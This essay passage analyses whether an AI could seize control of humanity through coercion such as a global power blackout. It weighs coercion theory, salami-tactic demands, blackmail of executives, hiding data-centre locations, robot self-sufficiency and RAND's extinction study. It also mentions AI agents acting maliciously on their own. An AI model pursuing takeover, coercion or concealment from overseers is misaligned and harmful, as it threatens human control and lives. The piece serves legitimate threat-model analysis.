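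The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, found that current AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

### Would people submit?

Pape's decision rule suggests that a blackout would be a poor way to make people accept permanent rule by an AI. Suppose that the invented government described earlier would find losing self-rule for ever ten times as bad as losing its province, so that B is 1,000, and that its chance of keeping self-rule by fighting is only 5 percent. If the expected cost of fighting on is still 27, then:

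R = 1,000 × 0.05 − 27 = 23

This is the same R it had when it was defending the province with even odds. It would concede only if its chance of success fell below 2.7 percent or its expected costs rose above 50. Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion works less often when the attacker demands a change of leadership. This also suggests that coercion would be less likely to work in an AI takeover, which would replace every government's leadership at once.

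A threat to kill everyone would change the calculation. If extinction also counts as 1,000, and resisting makes it 10 percent likely, the expected loss from resisting is at least 100 and R falls to −50 or lower. Surrender would then be better, provided it was safer. A worldwide blackout lasting months might be a threat on that scale, but a blackout of a few weeks is not.

Surrender is safer only if people can trust the AI to stop attacking. Schelling's point about assurance matters more here than in any of the wars, because people who had given up their weapons and their control of computers would have no way to punish a broken promise. Anyone who bargained with one copy of an AI would also have to wonder whether the other copies would keep the agreement.

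The promise would be most believable while the AI depended on people. A conqueror who needs workers has a selfish reason to keep them alive, and so would an AI that needed engineers to run its power stations. That reason would disappear once robots could do the work. AISafety.info, an introductory website, similarly suggests that an AI roughly as powerful as humanity might make deals or trade, while a much more capable one might try to seize control.

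Also, nobody could surrender on behalf of humanity. Each government would decide for itself, and a blackout that cut its communications would make it harder to agree on terms or pass on orders.

### Asking for less

An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by making small demands. Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom quickly, and China agreed to border talks in 1969 after Soviet nuclear threats. Suppose an AI asks for something worth 20 out of the 1,000, such as control of one data centre. If the government has an even chance of keeping the data centre by resisting, at the same expected cost of 27, then:

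R = 20 × 0.5 − 27 = −17

The government gives it up. Fifty such demands would add up to the whole 1,000, and each concession would have looked sensible. Schelling called this salami tactics.

People may notice the pattern, though, and treat the next small demand as part of a much larger one. Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938 but went to war over Poland a year later. By the time a government decides to resist, its earlier concessions may have reduced its chance of winning. An AI could also hide the connection between its demands by making them through different companies, officials or criminal gangs.

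An AI might need very few people to give in. Karnofsky imagines threats against political leaders, or against the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs. Blackmailing an executive is more like a ransomware attack than the bombing of Hanoi, because the victim can protect himself by letting other people bear the harm. The record of whole societies refusing to submit is therefore weak evidence about whether such threats would work.

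The AI might not have to threaten anyone. In *AI 2027*, governments hand over control because the AI makes their countries richer and stronger. If people will give up control willingly, attacking their electricity supply would be a mistake, because it would warn them.

### Unable to resist

The bombing record is weaker evidence about whether attacks can incapacitate a society than about whether they can make it submit, because most attackers left important targets alone, such as Germany's power stations and, for long periods, much of North Vietnam's industry. Attackers who wanted a settlement also had reason to leave a government able to agree to one, which an AI that only wanted people out of the way would not need.

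The attackers also struck one country at a time, or a few at most. Ukraine can import electricity and transformers, but if every grid failed at once, there would be no imports, and the factories that make transformers would have no power. Food, clean water and medicine would run short everywhere. Nobody has seen how a modern society copes with this for months without outside help, so we can't infer from the survival of Ukraine or North Vietnam that the world would manage.

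There are still good reasons to doubt that a blackout would leave people helpless. Armed forces have their own generators and fuel, as most Iraqi units in Kuwait did in 1991. Even the biological attack in *AI 2027* misses sailors on submarines and people in bunkers.

People might need very few supplies to fight back, like the guerrillas in South Vietnam. An AI that runs in a few known data centres is vulnerable to air strikes, sabotage and power cuts, so a single air force squadron, or some determined people cutting cables, could do it serious harm. A blackout would therefore have to be very thorough to protect the AI from attack.

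The AI would be more likely to succeed if nobody knew where it was running. The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes would officially belong to humans, and there could be many such sites. With telephones and the internet down, investigators would struggle to trace the sites or even to work out who had attacked. But the AI would still need some network connections to coordinate its copies, and investigators could look for those.

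A blackout might also disable people without putting the AI in charge. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. They argue that people can lose control "through sufficient AI disruption alone", without any AI gaining it. Disruption on that scale could kill a great many people without being a takeover.

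### The AI needs electricity too

An AI that shut down the world's power grids would threaten its own data centres, along with the repair crews, cooling systems and chip factories that keep them running. People can live without electricity, at least for a while, but computers stop as soon as they lose power. Saddam's officials could run their offices on generators during the 1991 blackout. A large data centre needs far more power than an office, and its generators need fuel deliveries.

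An AI could try to limit the damage to itself by sparing the regions where it runs, building its own power supply beforehand, or controlling the switches instead of wrecking the equipment. Chips already installed could also keep working for some time without replacements. But an area that still had power during a continent-wide blackout would be easy to find. And if the AI left the equipment intact, crews could turn the power back on.

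In the longer run, the AI would need robots that could do without people. The forum post on robotic infrastructure describes this as the central requirement for any AI that wants to rule a world without humans. The robots would have to mine, build, make repairs and produce more robots. Chip factories would be the hardest part, and the post's rough guess is that the build-up might take around a year. The post also says the robot economy would eventually have to be about as large as today's world economy, which would be hard to hide.

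Others expect it to take much longer. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, describes sceptics who cite the time needed to build factories and the effect of regulations. If they are right, and limits on computing power also slow AI progress, automation could spread over decades. *AI 2027* assumes a much faster build-up, with the government's help.

An AI whose robots ran its own mines, factories and power stations might no longer depend on people, but it would also have much less reason to cause a blackout, because it would already be close to winning. It might still cut people's power as part of a final attack, much as air forces hit radar stations before sending in bombers. An AI without robots would have more to gain from disabling its opponents, but a blackout would be far more likely to disable it too, because it would still depend on people.

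### Holding power afterwards

An AI that still had its own electricity after the blackout could supply some to other people. If it restored power and food to obedient towns first, it might win a good deal of cooperation, much as Saddam's government gained leverage over families through rationing. This would be more likely to work if people did not know the AI had caused the blackout.

To do this, the AI would need something to distribute, someone to distribute it, and a way to deal with people who refused. American troops took Baghdad quickly in 2003 but still had to fight an insurgency. Rival AIs are another problem, according to the forum post. While one AI is consolidating its hold on a country, others might take over elsewhere, leaving the world divided between several of them.

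Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. The comparison is useful because the plotters did not have to disable the country. They already commanded the soldiers, and they wanted a working state to rule. An AI that gained the obedience of an army or a police force could also seize power this way, and would want to keep the infrastructure running.

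The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future. A blackout directly does only the second. The other two require the AI to keep governing, or at least keep making the important decisions, after the emergency ends.

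### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, but not a worldwide blackout.

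The team thought that even detonating all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team worried more about the climate scenario. A few hundred million tons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone noticing.

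In every case the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, win human help and avoid detection, and be able to keep running without people. It would also need that last ability to survive a long blackout. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be very hard, though not impossible.

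Critics who work on existential risk replied that the study had used the wrong threshold. They worry most about a lasting loss of control, which requires far fewer deaths. An AI that ruled humanity could kill people later, by any method and over any length of time. The critics also objected that a very intelligent AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND had chosen.

The critics are right on the first point, so RAND's findings on extinction don't settle whether an AI could take over. But their main historical example is a poor precedent for a takeover by remote attack. They cite the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed, by their figures, 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. By then the German army had nearly beaten the Dutch on the ground and was ready to occupy their cities. To get the same result, an AI would need a comparable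 force of robots or of people willing to take its orders.
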